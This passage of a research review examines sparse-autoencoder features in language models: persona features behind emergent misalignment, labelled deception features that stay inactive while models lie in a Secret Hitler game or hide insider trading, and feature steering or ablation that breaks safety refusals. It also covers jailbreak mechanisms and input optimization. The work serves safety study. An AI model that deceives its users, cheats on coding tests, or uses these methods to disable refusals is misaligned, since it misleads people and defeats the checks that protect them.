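The before-and-after comparison can miss important features, because the features whose activity changes most may not cause the behavior. It also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), a December post from OpenAI, instead uses a form of attribution, which needs only the misbehaving model. Anthropic had used attribution to study refusal in Claude 3 Sonnet.

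They sampled a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, and estimated how much each feature contributed to each answer. With d for the feature's direction, a for the activation at one token of the prompt, and ā for the average activation over many prompts, the estimate is:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The loss measures how improbable the answer is under the model, and its gradient, g, gives the rate at which the loss changes with the activation. The first factor therefore measures how strongly moving the activation along the feature's direction would favor the answer. The second measures how far the activation already lies in that direction, compared with the average. A feature scores highly only if both factors are large.

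Suppose one feature's reading is 4 above average, but pushing along it has no effect on the answer, so its score is 4 × 0 = 0. Another feature's reading is only 1 above average, but each unit lowers the loss by 0.5, so its score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Attribution therefore ranks the second feature above the first, the reverse of a ranking by activity. The researchers averaged the scores over the prompt, subtracted the good answer's score from the bad answer's, and averaged again over many pairs. The formula assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate, so they also checked the top features by steering.

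Two ways of ranking features, by attribution and by change in activation, were compared on two models. One model had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and the comparison used 35 pairs of its answers. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and the comparison used 148 pairs. In both models, the top 100 features by attribution had a larger average effect on the bad behavior and included more features that could raise or lower it, so comparing activations had missed some features that influence the behavior.

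The same feature ranked first in both models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative" because steering with it produced aggressive and extreme rhetoric. It raised misalignment by 53% and unwarranted agreement by 40%, more than any other feature from either ranking. They don't say whether the comparison of activations also picked it out, so that method may not have missed it.

This feature activated most strongly on long, heated political arguments. A label based on those texts would be accurate but would omit that the feature can make a model flatter its users, so someone searching a dictionary's labels for "flattery" or "sycophancy" would not find it.

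### Replications in open-weight models

GPT-4o's weights and OpenAI's dictionary are not public, so replications in models anyone can download are valuable. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice. They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features and looked for the ones whose directions best matched the average change in activations. From the top 200 in each model, they picked ten that seemed relevant to misalignment, based on labels, steering effects and their own judgment.

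Ablating those ten features at a single layer substantially reduced misaligned answers while leaving the models coherent, so the features were helping to cause the misalignment. They don't fully explain it, because some misalignment remained after the ablation.

In Llama, the features rose even after training on good medical advice, though by less. Arditi and Chen suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these features so heavily that any further training weakens that suppression a little. If so, a rise in a "villain" feature would be weak evidence that the new training data was bad. The choice of features was fairly stable across three random seeds for the fine-tuning, with 145 of the top 200 features in Llama and 158 in Qwen appearing every time.

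Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the work to four models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and identified the 200 features that had risen most in each domain. From these, they selected about 30 per model whose labels suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, toxicity or sarcasm, then turned them up in the original models. The misalignment rates in the table are shares of 240 answers to eight open-ended questions. The steering results include only runs with at most 10% incoherent answers.

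| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

In Gemma 3, a single feature produced far more misalignment than any of the fine-tuning did. It activates on attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, so it resembles OpenAI's toxic persona feature. The central result therefore holds outside GPT-4o, although the effect was much weaker in Qwen.

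To measure how much the labels helped, Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same pool of features that had risen most. A random feature's best misalignment rate averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features selected by label. The labels were therefore informative, but only about 20% of the selected features caused any misalignment. The size of a feature's rise again did not predict its effect.

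Turning features down also reduced misalignment, but the best features for causing it were not always the best for removing it. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, the strongest ones failed to restore good behavior across all three domains. In Llama, turning up a feature for the assistant describing its own role reduced misalignment after medical fine-tuning from 22.9% to 1.7%. As with refusal, a feature that can produce a behavior is not always one the model uses to produce it.

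### Where persona features come from

If fine-tuning only amplifies personas, the model must have learned them earlier. Vetter and colleagues looked for likely sources by running their models on a million web documents and recording which documents most activated 23 of the features that caused misalignment. The documents came from an open collection of web text, used as a stand-in for the models' pretraining data, which is not public.

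Fictional villains came up often in the documents, as did accounts of coercion and control, including first-person accounts of abuse. The sarcasm features were active on mocking text about many subjects. Many of the documents were opinion posts or fan pages about fictional characters, so the material behind a "harmful" feature need not be harmful itself. The study found correlations and doesn't show that such documents created the features. Testing this directly would require adding such documents to the pretraining data or removing them, which the researchers could not afford.

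Fine-tuning a finished model on a feature's 1,000 most activating documents raised that feature's activity in 21 of 23 cases but did not produce coherent misalignment. When the documents were rewritten as tidy answers to questions, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. But when GPT-4o-mini used the documents only as inspiration for new questions and answers, fine-tuning on the result gave a misalignment rate of up to 10.4% with little incoherence. Fine-tuning the same model on questions and answers inspired by random documents gave a rate of 4.0%.

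Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. On this view, text about villains activates the model's representation of a villain, but the assistant starts acting like one only when the training data shows an assistant doing so. Their experiment can't settle this, because the synthetic data differed from the web text in format and was also written by a model.

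Other evidence also suggests that personas form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied directions for character traits, called persona vectors, which researchers find without an SAE. In the open model OLMo-3, these vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from very early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat models.

### Plain lies with inactive deception features

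*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used the party game Secret Hitler to test whether language models lie. In the game, a hidden leader tries to win an election without being recognized. Each model received an invented record of the first five rounds and was told it was the hidden leader. In the sixth round, the other players demanded to know which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. The rules banned lying, but nobody enforced them.

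All 38 models tested on the main version lied at least once. They included models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so the study provides little evidence of how often each one lies. Grok 3, for example, lied in 2 trials out of 10. The prompt also included instructions to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the results don't show that the models would lie without such encouragement.

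For Gemma 2, one of the two models they examined, the researchers used a dictionary of about 16,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. They searched the labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation" and checked whether the matching features were active during the lies. Features labeled for betrayal, political falsehoods, manipulation and misinformation were mostly inactive. Only one, labeled for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The features also stayed inactive on examples from an earlier experiment, in which an AI stockbroker hid its insider trading from its managers.

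Researchers turned more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B up and down using tools from the interpretability company Goodfire. Turning the features labeled for deception up or down did not stop the model from lying about which side it was on. The tools did work on ordinary topics, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

An appendix records some exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally stopped the lying, but it also badly damaged the model's coherence. Raising a feature for people falling for trickery made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise wouldn't, and raising one for the linking words in formal declarations led to guilty confessions. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that some edits that broke the model might have removed a feature it needed both to lie and to play the game at all. Their evidence shows that searching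 for "deception" is an unreliable way to find a control for lying, but it doesn't show that the dictionary contains no such control.

A second experiment used overall patterns of feature activity instead of the labels. Llama 70B was given 149 versions of an insider-trading scenario, and its responses were sorted by whether it made the illegal trade, found the trade but didn't make it, or did neither. In a comparison of average feature activity, the prompts that led to a trade and those that led to a refusal formed visibly separate clusters, both with a dictionary for the 70B model and with another for an 8B version of Llama.

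DeLeeuw and colleagues read this as a sign that the features capture ethical decision-making, which seems too generous. In the smaller model, the features that best separated the groups had labels such as "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". The prompts were worded differently, and the features may only reflect that. The comparison was also between making a trade and refusing one, which isn't the same as lying and telling the truth.

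*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) provides a better test of unlabeled patterns. It trained classifiers to recognize several kinds of lie in Gemma 2 27B. Classifiers that used SAE features at one layer generally did about as well as those that used the raw activations, or slightly worse. So the SAE features together retain information about lying, even if no single feature has the right label. But they gave no clear advantage over the raw activations, which anyone with the model's weights already has.

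### Topic and behavior

The simplest explanation for the contrast is that a feature can represent deception as a topic without contributing to the model's own deception. Texts about deception usually mention it, as when a journalist accuses a politician of misleading voters, but a lie contains no such signal. A hidden leader who claims to be on the other side uses the same words as a player who really is, and only the role given earlier in the prompt makes the claim false. A feature that responds to the vocabulary of deception can therefore stay inactive during a lie even if its label is accurate.

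No one has tested this explanation on the features in the Secret Agenda experiments, but there is good evidence that reasoning features have a similar problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that were more active on reasoning than on other text and inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. Many of them apparently tracked the words that tend to accompany reasoning.

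OpenAI's persona feature avoided this problem mainly because the researchers selected it by its effect on behavior. The texts that activate it may also matter. They are mostly lines spoken by unpleasant characters, so the feature is active when the model is predicting what such a character will say next. Turning it up during the assistant's answer could plausibly make the assistant talk like that character.

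Some features on a topic can therefore affect behavior while others on the same topic don't. Wang and colleagues searched a copy of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests, looking for features that made the original model more deceptive. One of the most effective was highly active on conversations in which one character lies to another. Turning it up made GPT-4o more likely to answer confidently when the question required a tool it didn't have. This feature would have been labeled "deception", and it did affect a deceptive behavior.

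Even when a feature is selected by its effect, its name can be misleading if that effect is poorly defined. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then had a user ask for it. They counted withholding the word as deception. Using transcoders, they found 112 features that could switch the model between revealing and withholding the word, and focused on the ten that appeared most often.

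Turning the ten features down made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Turning them up was much less reliable. It made the model withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but it also made the model reveal the word in 50% of the cases where it had withheld it. The two most central features had labels about confidentiality and obscuring information, which describe the task well. But keeping a secret when instructed to is closer to following instructions than to lying, and an ordinary assistant might need the same features to protect a password.

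A feature's effect also depends on the behavior being tested. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered Llama 3.3 70B with features related to deception and role-play, again from a Goodfire dictionary. One of them had the same label, about tactical deception and misdirection, as a feature that failed to stop the lies in the Secret Agenda game. In this study, turning such features down made the model claim to be conscious almost every time it was asked, and turning them up made such claims much rarer. The same kind of steering also changed the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed around common misconceptions.

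These results are compatible with those of DeLeeuw and colleagues, because a feature may influence how a model describes itself or answers trivia without affecting whether it lies when its instructions reward lying. In the game, the lie may depend more on features for playing a role or trying to win, which a search for "deception" would not find. Nobody knows whether the model's claims about consciousness are true, so the change in those claims can't show that the features control honesty.

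The experiments differ in other ways that could matter. OpenAI's dictionary had 2.1 million features, while the one for Gemma 2 had about 16,000 and may have had no separate feature for strategic lying. OpenAI also had an aligned version of each misaligned model for comparison, and the misaligned models misbehaved blatantly enough for another model to grade. DeLeeuw and colleagues had no honest version of the players. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is similarly hard to study because a deliberate mistake can look just like an accidental one.

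Someone with access to the model's weights can select features more reliably by their effects than by their labels, but needs a way to recognize the behavior. Wang and colleagues tested a method without this requirement, ranking features using only the fine-tuning data and leaving out the 44 prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, although two of the ten strongest features fell outside the top 1,000. The ranking could therefore produce a short list of candidates, but the team still needed the 44 prompts to measure which of them made the model misbehave.

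## Can weak points be listed by reading or screening the dictionary?

Someone with a model's weights could list its weak points by reading the dictionary's labels and picking out features that sound dangerous, or by changing features one at a time and recording what the model does. Labeling a million features costs about $200, by Paulo and colleagues' estimate, while testing requires running the model many times for each feature. On the evidence so far, labels are almost no help in predicting which features can make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Tests find features with real effects, but the published counts of such features are less impressive than they look.

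### Harmless labels on the strongest features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 features from a Goodfire dictionary for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the model with each feature while it responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set with ten categories such as fraud, malware and harassment. Without steering, the model refused all 100. A second model judged whether each response contained usable harmful content, counting gibberish as safe. People who checked 100 of the responses it judged harmful agreed with it on 94.

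On average, the steered model complied with 4.6% of the requests. Of the 1,000 features, 817 each broke at least one refusal when used for steering, and the most effective broke 35. The strongest features had harmless labels about verbs that express possibility, lists of options and brand identity, so someone searching the labels for "harm" or "refusal" would have missed them.

Screening features by their similarity to a known refusal direction would also have missed the most effective ones. The researchers compared the 30 most effective features with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described. The average cosine similarity was 0.03, where 1 means two directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular.

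An accurate label may not indicate a feature's side effects. When the team steered with a feature for Portuguese, the feature had the effect its label described, but the model also complied with a harmful request it had previously refused.

Korznikov and colleagues also steered the model with 1,000 random directions, and average compliance was 4.6%, the same as with SAE features. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from pushing the activation at all, rather than from what the feature represents. The comparison is imperfect because they applied the random directions at the middle layer and the SAE features at a later one, where random directions usually have less effect. In a matched test on a single request, compliance was 1 to 4 percentage points higher with SAE features, so features may be slightly more dangerous than random directions.

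Directions that researchers build for ordinary purposes can do the same. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering the models to answer in JSON, a data format, lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 85% to 75% in Llama 2 7B, from 85% to 70% in Gemma 7B, and from 25% to 23% in Llama 3 8B.

A feature that broke a refusal in one category of harm was often little more likely than the average feature to break one in another. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that developers can't screen out dangerous features by trying each one on a few requests. Someone with the model's weights who wants to find these features has a similar problem, because a feature's success on one request is weak evidence that it will work on another.

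Outsiders can sometimes do this kind of steering without the weights, if a company sells access to it. Goodfire offered a public service that let customers steer Llama 3.1 8B, and steering with the brand-identity feature at the default settings made the model write a scam email. The model often added a disclaimer or a fictional excuse and then complied.

### What 817 out of 1,000 means

The figure of 817 makes it sound as if most of the dictionary were dangerous. But each feature had 100 chances, and with that many chances even a low success rate produces a high count. Suppose that every combination of feature and request succeeded independently with a probability of 4.6%. The chance that a feature breaks at least one refusal would then be:

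1 − (1 − 0.046)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.954¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.991

If all 1,000 features were identical and none were special, about 991 would pass. The researchers observed only 817, so that count can't be read as 817 distinct weak points.

Since the count was lower than 991, the features must differ in effectiveness, with successes concentrated in some and absent from others. Differences between requests can't explain the shortfall. Some requests were much easier to unlock than others (with random steering, Llama complied 13% of the time on fraud and 0.1% on sexual content), but for a given average, uneven requests make total failure less likely. For example, a feature fails on both of two requests 25% of the time if each has a 50% chance of success, but only 9% of the time if the chances are 90% and 10%. The best result also suggests that the features differ, because the best of 1,000 equally effective features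 would probably break only 12 or 13 refusals, far fewer than the 35 observed.

The paper gives the number of features that broke at least five refusals as 353 in the text and 668 in a figure caption. Its other results favor the lower number. If 82% of features break at least one refusal, 82% of those break at least two, and so on, then the average is 0.82 / 0.18, or about 4.6 refusals per feature, and about one feature in 1,000 reaches 35. Both numbers match the paper. The share that reaches five is 0.82⁵, or about 37%, which is close to 353 and far from 668.

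This pattern also suggests that the transfer is weak. A feature that broke one randomly chosen refusal would break about 9% of the others, which is twice the average.

Random directions varied in a similar way. In Llama, 387 of the 1,000 random directions broke at least five refusals, and in Qwen2.5 7B, 313 did. If 353 is the right figure for SAE features, someone looking for a direction that breaks several refusals would have done about as well with random ones, though this comparison also involves different layers. Finding the best feature still required testing all of them, and its score of 35 is probably inflated because the researchers used the same 100 requests to select and score it.

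### Why a label and an effect can differ

Most labels come from texts that activate a feature, so they reflect only its encoder row. The effect of steering depends on the feature's decoder direction and on what later layers do with it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two sides separately. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most favors when passed straight through the model's final step, which converts activations into a score for every token. They then calculated two scores:

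Input score = share of the feature's strongest activating tokens that are on the list

Output score = P(after steering) − P(before steering), with P = (1 − r/V) × p

Here p is the probability of the best-ranked token on the list, r is that token's rank among all possible next tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. If 15 of a feature's 20 strongest activating tokens are on its list, its input score is 0.75. The output score is high only if turning the feature up makes a listed token much more likely.

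One feature was strongly active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Turning it up did nothing at first and eventually made the model repeat the word "school". Another feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up made the model write coherently about hair. In a sample of 100 features per layer from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, few scored high on both measures. Features in early layers mostly had high input scores, those in late layers mostly had high output scores, and those in the middle layers scored low on both. In Llama, random steering broke refusals most easily in the middle layers. If both patterns hold across model families, the tokens associated with a feature are least informative in the layers where steering does the most harm.

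Dropping features with low output scores improved steering. On a benchmark that scores steered answers for topic, fluency and relevance, it raised the average at one layer of Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55. Asking for the topic in the prompt instead of steering scored 1.08.

Labels can also describe a feature's effects directly. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had a model write labels from the tokens that a feature promotes. To test a label, they showed a judge three sets of text, one written with the feature turned up and two with other features turned up, and asked which set matched the label. For one group of Gemma 2 2B features, the judge chose correctly 49.2% of the time with ordinary labels and 56.5% with labels based on promoted tokens, compared with the third expected from guessing. Labels based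 on both activating texts and promoted tokens did best overall. One feature was active on texts about business competition and promoted the idea of war. Neither description is a good label alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Better labels of this kind would still not have exposed the features in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Output-based labels summarize the tokens that a feature promotes in general, which does not show how the model responds to a request for malware. The Portuguese feature, for example, would presumably still be labeled "Portuguese".

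A feature's effect also depends on how strongly it is steered. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose label concerned an AI's disclaimers about itself. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Turning the feature up eventually reduced this to zero, the opposite of what the label suggests. At an intermediate strength, the model dropped the disclaimers and spoke like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. When it was turned down, the model stopped giving disclaimers and spoke as a collective "we". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then checked the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no others that changed the model's voice coherently, because steering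 strong enough to change the voice had already degraded the text. The effect may therefore be uncommon, or Qwen may be a poor model for finding it.

Even at a fixed strength, one feature can have different effects in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. The average cosine similarity between pairs of these changes is close to 1 if the feature always has the same effect, and near zero or below if the effects scatter or cancel.

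Few features had consistent effects. The researchers used three dictionaries to test features involved in recalling which country a city is in. Among the features with enough data to analyze, 5 of 7,715 had effects in a single consistent direction in one dictionary, 14 of 1,167 in another and 6 of 1,750 in the third. The same was true of only three of the 239 features active in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. This is unsurprising because a feature that helps with copying has to favor "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

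Hoang and colleagues did not study refusal. A model can refuse in many words, so scattered effects on the next token don't rule out a consistent effect on refusal. But their results make the weak transfer between harmful requests less surprising. They also show why weak points are hard to list. An entry that gives one effect per feature leaves out the contexts and strengths at which the effect occurs.

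### Screening features by ablation

The alternative is to ignore labels and test features for their effect on refusal. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) did this with transcoders for five models of up to 8 billion parameters. The largest set, for Qwen3-8B, covered all 36 layers and contained about 5.9 million features.

Ablating that many features one by one would take too long, so Swain and Dutta first narrowed them down by activity. They ran 86,157 prompts through the model and sorted the responses into benign answers, refusals and successful jailbreaks. They recorded only the most active features for each prompt, and 35,831 features, about 0.6% of the total, appeared in these records. From these, they selected the 50 that were most consistently more active on refused requests than on benign ones. They ablated each one on up to 100 refused requests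 on which it was active, and another model judged whether the refusal had turned into compliance. They called a feature validated if this happened at least once.

| Model | Type | Candidates that flipped at least one refusal | Largest share flipped by one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chat | 42 of 50 | 53.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Chat | 39 of 50 | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Chat | 50 of 50 | 79.1% |
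| Gemma 2 2B | Base | 47 of 50 | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Base | 50 of 50 | 73.3% |

The lists were fairly stable when Swain and Dutta repeated the whole search in three of the models with HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests. In Gemma 3 4B, 33 of the 39 features found with HarmBench were also on the original list. The overlap was 15 of 21 in Qwen3-1.7B and 31 of 43 in Llama 3.2 1B.

The researchers were mainly interested in features that other features keep inactive. A feature may be inactive because nothing in the text drives it, or because the text does drive it but other active features push it below its threshold. Swain and Dutta call the second case suppression, which occurs in a transcoder when the output direction of an earlier feature has a negative dot product with the encoder row of a later one. They propose that a jailbreak can work by wrapping a request in material,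 such as a fictional story, that activates the suppressors of features needed for refusal.

The test for this used another model to rewrite refused requests until the target complied. In Qwen3-8B, six of the ten features examined were 18% to 60% less active on the successful rewrites, while the suppression acting on them roughly doubled or tripled. The other four became more active. In Qwen3-1.7B, the top-ranked feature was 80% less active, while its suppression quadrupled.

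They also tested suppression directly by amplifying a feature's suppressors without changing the prompt. At the strongest setting, the feature's activity fell by 42%, and 29% of refusals flipped. Amplifying randomly chosen active features from the same layers in the same way lowered the feature's activity by 6% and flipped 5% of refusals. This is the best-controlled result in the study and good evidence that these links between features affect refusal.

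Restoring refusal was much harder. In Gemma 2 2B, returning a single feature to its original strength on a jailbreak prompt made the model refuse again in 27 of 182 cases (14.8%), as one would expect if refusal depends on several features at once.

Jailbreaks did not always suppress the features whose ablation had the largest effects. The Gemma 3 feature whose ablation flipped 82.5% of refusals became 16% more active on successful jailbreaks. Someone with access to the weights who sorted features by ablation effect would have ranked it first, but would have learned little from it about which inputs get past the unedited model.

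Swain and Dutta therefore rank features by a combined score:

Score = drive × suppression × share of refusals flipped

The score is the product of drive, suppression and the share of refusals flipped. Drive is how strongly refused requests push the feature toward activity. Drive and suppression are measured in standard deviations above or below the average for validated features. The score is meant to be high only when all three terms are high, but two negative terms also give a positive product. The fifth-ranked feature in Gemma 3 4B, for example, scores 0.35 with below-average drive (−0.72), below-average suppression (−0.68) and 72% of refusals flipped. The ranking therefore mixes features that are more suppressed than average with features that are less suppressed than average.

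### How demanding is a single flip?

Flipping one refusal in up to 100 attempts is a low bar, for the same reason that 817 was an unimpressive count. Some refusals will flip for reasons that have nothing to do with the feature, because almost any edit changes the wording of an answer and the judge sometimes makes mistakes. If each attempt has a small background chance of counting as a flip, many useless features will pass:

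| Background chance per attempt | Chance of at least one flip in 100 | Expected passes among 50 useless features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 20 |
| 1% | 63% | 32 |
| 2% | 87% | 43 |
| 5% | 99% | 50 |

A background rate just under 2% would be enough to produce 42 passes out of 50. It is hard to tell whether the real rate is that high, because Swain and Dutta report no count for randomly chosen features ablated in the same way. Their random control, which flipped 5% of refusals, was part of the suppression experiment and used a different edit. The three judge models they compared agreed on 93.6% to 96.5% of the labels for successful jailbreaks, which is enough disagreement to allow for a background rate of 1% or 2%.

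The failed candidates are evidence against a much higher background flip rate. At 5%, almost no feature would get through 100 attempts without a flip, yet 8 candidates in Qwen3-8B and 11 in Gemma 3 4B flipped nothing. A background rate of a few percent also can't explain the larger effects. All 47 validated features in Gemma 2 2B flipped at least 20% of refusals, and the ten top-ranked features in Qwen3-8B flipped between 22% and 54%. So although the number of validated features is weak evidence, the strongest individual effects are probably real in some sense.

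It is less clear whether those flips produce harmful help. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B are base models, which continue text and have had no training to refuse. Their "refusals" mostly wander off the subject. When Swain and Dutta gave Gemma 2 2B a request for an interview script that would screen out pregnant applicants, the unedited model drifted into a math exercise about phone subscriptions. With a feature ablated, it wrote the same exercise and filled in the table. This pair comes from a set they selected to show the greatest differences. In two of the three published examples from Qwen3-8B, the ablated model no longer refused but gave little help, because it wrote as if it were the user, describing what "I need" for a scam.

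Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, found far smaller effects from single features. They ablated individual SAE features in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, choosing those most closely aligned with refusal. They counted an answer as a jailbreak only if it was both unsafe and coherent. No single feature raised the jailbreak rate above 4%, and the average effect was below 0.2%.

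Ablating large sets of features had more effect. Ablating 1,600 features aligned with refusal raised the jailbreak rate to 21.9%, compared with 1.5% for 1,600 random features, so the choice of features mattered. But 1,600 is about a tenth of that dictionary, too many to be much use as a list of weak points. In a separate check, ablating the random set also cut the model's accuracy on school math from 70% to 38%, so ablating features can do serious damage with little effect on refusal.

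Luo and colleagues also found that the measured jailbreak rate can depend heavily on which classifier judges the answers. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a standard safety classifier counted 47.7% of answers as jailbreaks after a large ablation. A second classifier, which checks whether the answer carries out the request, counted 0.8%. Most of the apparent jailbreaks were text that looked unsafe but did not do what the user had asked. The two classifiers agreed much better on the 9B model, so the problem may be worst in small models. Four of the five models that Swain and Dutta tested have 4 billion parameters or fewer.

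The two studies have no model in common, and they differ in other ways that could explain the gap. Swain and Dutta searched every layer and chose features by their activity, while Luo and colleagues used one layer and chose features by their direction. Selection by activity may work better. Ablating 50 random features that are active on refused requests, with the same models and judge, would show how much of the larger effect is due to the selection.

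### What a one-by-one search leaves out

Swain and Dutta took about 12 minutes to test each feature on a top-end NVIDIA chip. At that rate, testing all 5.9 million features in Qwen3-8B would take one chip about 1.2 million hours, or 135 years, though a large company could spread the work over thousands of chips. Testing only the 35,831 features in the activity records would take one chip about 300 days.

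Backup features can still cause refusal when others are suppressed, so a thorough search would also have to cover combinations, and those 35,831 features form about 642 million pairs. Prakash and colleagues avoided this by searching for a set of features separately for each prompt, but that produces a different list for each one.

Ablation also finds only features that the model needs to refuse. It would miss one like OpenAI's toxic persona, which causes harmful behavior when it becomes more active. Finding such features requires turning them up, as Wang and colleagues did with their 1,000 candidates, but *The Rogue Scalpel* shows that this test easily gives positive results for both features and random directions.

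The first filter may be the most serious limitation for someone looking for unknown weaknesses. Swain and Dutta could consider only features that were strongly active on some of their 86,157 prompts, and kept only those more active on refusals. If a weakness has a rare trigger that none of the prompts contains, the feature behind it never becomes a candidate.

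## Can a feature be turned into an input that triggers the behavior?

To exploit a feature in a deployed model, outsiders need an input that does what steering does, changing the feature's activation and producing the behavior, but without editing the model. Researchers have become good at finding text that activates a chosen feature, but they have rarely checked whether that text also produces the behavior.

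### What a prompt can reproduce

Steering can put a model into internal states that no text produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves this for exact matches. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it can read only a finite number of prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position, so the activations that prompts can reach are isolated points in a continuous space. If the model's weights were randomly initialized, the probability that steering moves one of these points exactly onto another is zero. The proof covers random and difference-in-means directions. A direction designed to force a match at one token fails to match at the next.

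Mishra and colleagues also tested three chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer. A search through the vocabulary recovered the prompt behind an ordinary activation, but it failed at the first token when the activation had been steered against refusal or toward an "evil" persona. The nearest available tokens then mostly spelled out the original prompt, which the model answered as usual. A known type of jailbreak prompt did eventually make the Llama model comply, much as steering did, but its activations were further from the steered ones than those of the plain request.

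A model that is easy to steer may still resist prompt attacks. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training against internal disturbances. A text attack that worked on most of the other models never worked on this one, but steering succeeded on 91% of harmful requests.

The proof offers limited reassurance because an attacker doesn't need an exact match. A feature's strength is a single number, so many activations can produce the same strength. In the toy dictionary from the start of this report, (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, 2) both give the cooking feature a strength of 5. A text could therefore change a feature's strength as much as steering does without producing the same activation. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, Akar (2026) found that optimized inputs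 could almost fully reproduce the effect of a direction for answering in German, but only partly reproduce the effect of a direction against refusal.

### Finding text that activates a feature

The easiest way to find text that activates a feature is to reuse the passages that were used to label it. These come from a limited sample, so they may not include the feature's strongest triggers. The alternative is an automated search, in which a program repeatedly changes a text and keeps the changes that make the feature more active. Someone with the model's weights can use its internals to guide the search.

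This kind of search is called feature visualization, a term from research on image models. Text is harder to optimize than images because a program can adjust a pixel slightly but can only replace a word with another word. The resulting text is often gibberish.

Optimizing an input to activate a neuron can reveal meanings that examples from a text collection miss. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) studied a neuron associated with the word "race". The examples from their text collection were all about horse racing, but optimized inputs showed that the neuron also responded to motorbike racing.

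*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) is a benchmark for activating features with fluent text. It contains 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the main results cover 102 of the Gemma features. Fluency is measured by how predictable the text is to a language model, and only texts whose predictability falls within a range based on human writing are compared. On a subset of the texts, this measure had a 0.94 correlation with people's fluency ratings.

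Searches that used the model's internals did far better than GPT-4o, which worked only from each feature's label and known examples. The best search beat the strongest known activating text on 96.9% of features, and GPT-4o beat it on 17.3%.

These win rates are more trustworthy than the average strengths. On a scale where the strongest known text for each feature should score 1, the best search averaged 3.79 and GPT-4o averaged 0.45. But one known text scored 35.4, so the scale must be wrong for at least some features. A faulty scale doesn't affect the win rates, because they compare texts for the same feature.

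The fluency range was also loose. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, it allowed text whose typical token had a probability as low as about 1 in 8,000. Graham and colleagues conclude that current methods are not fluent or controllable enough for practical safety work.

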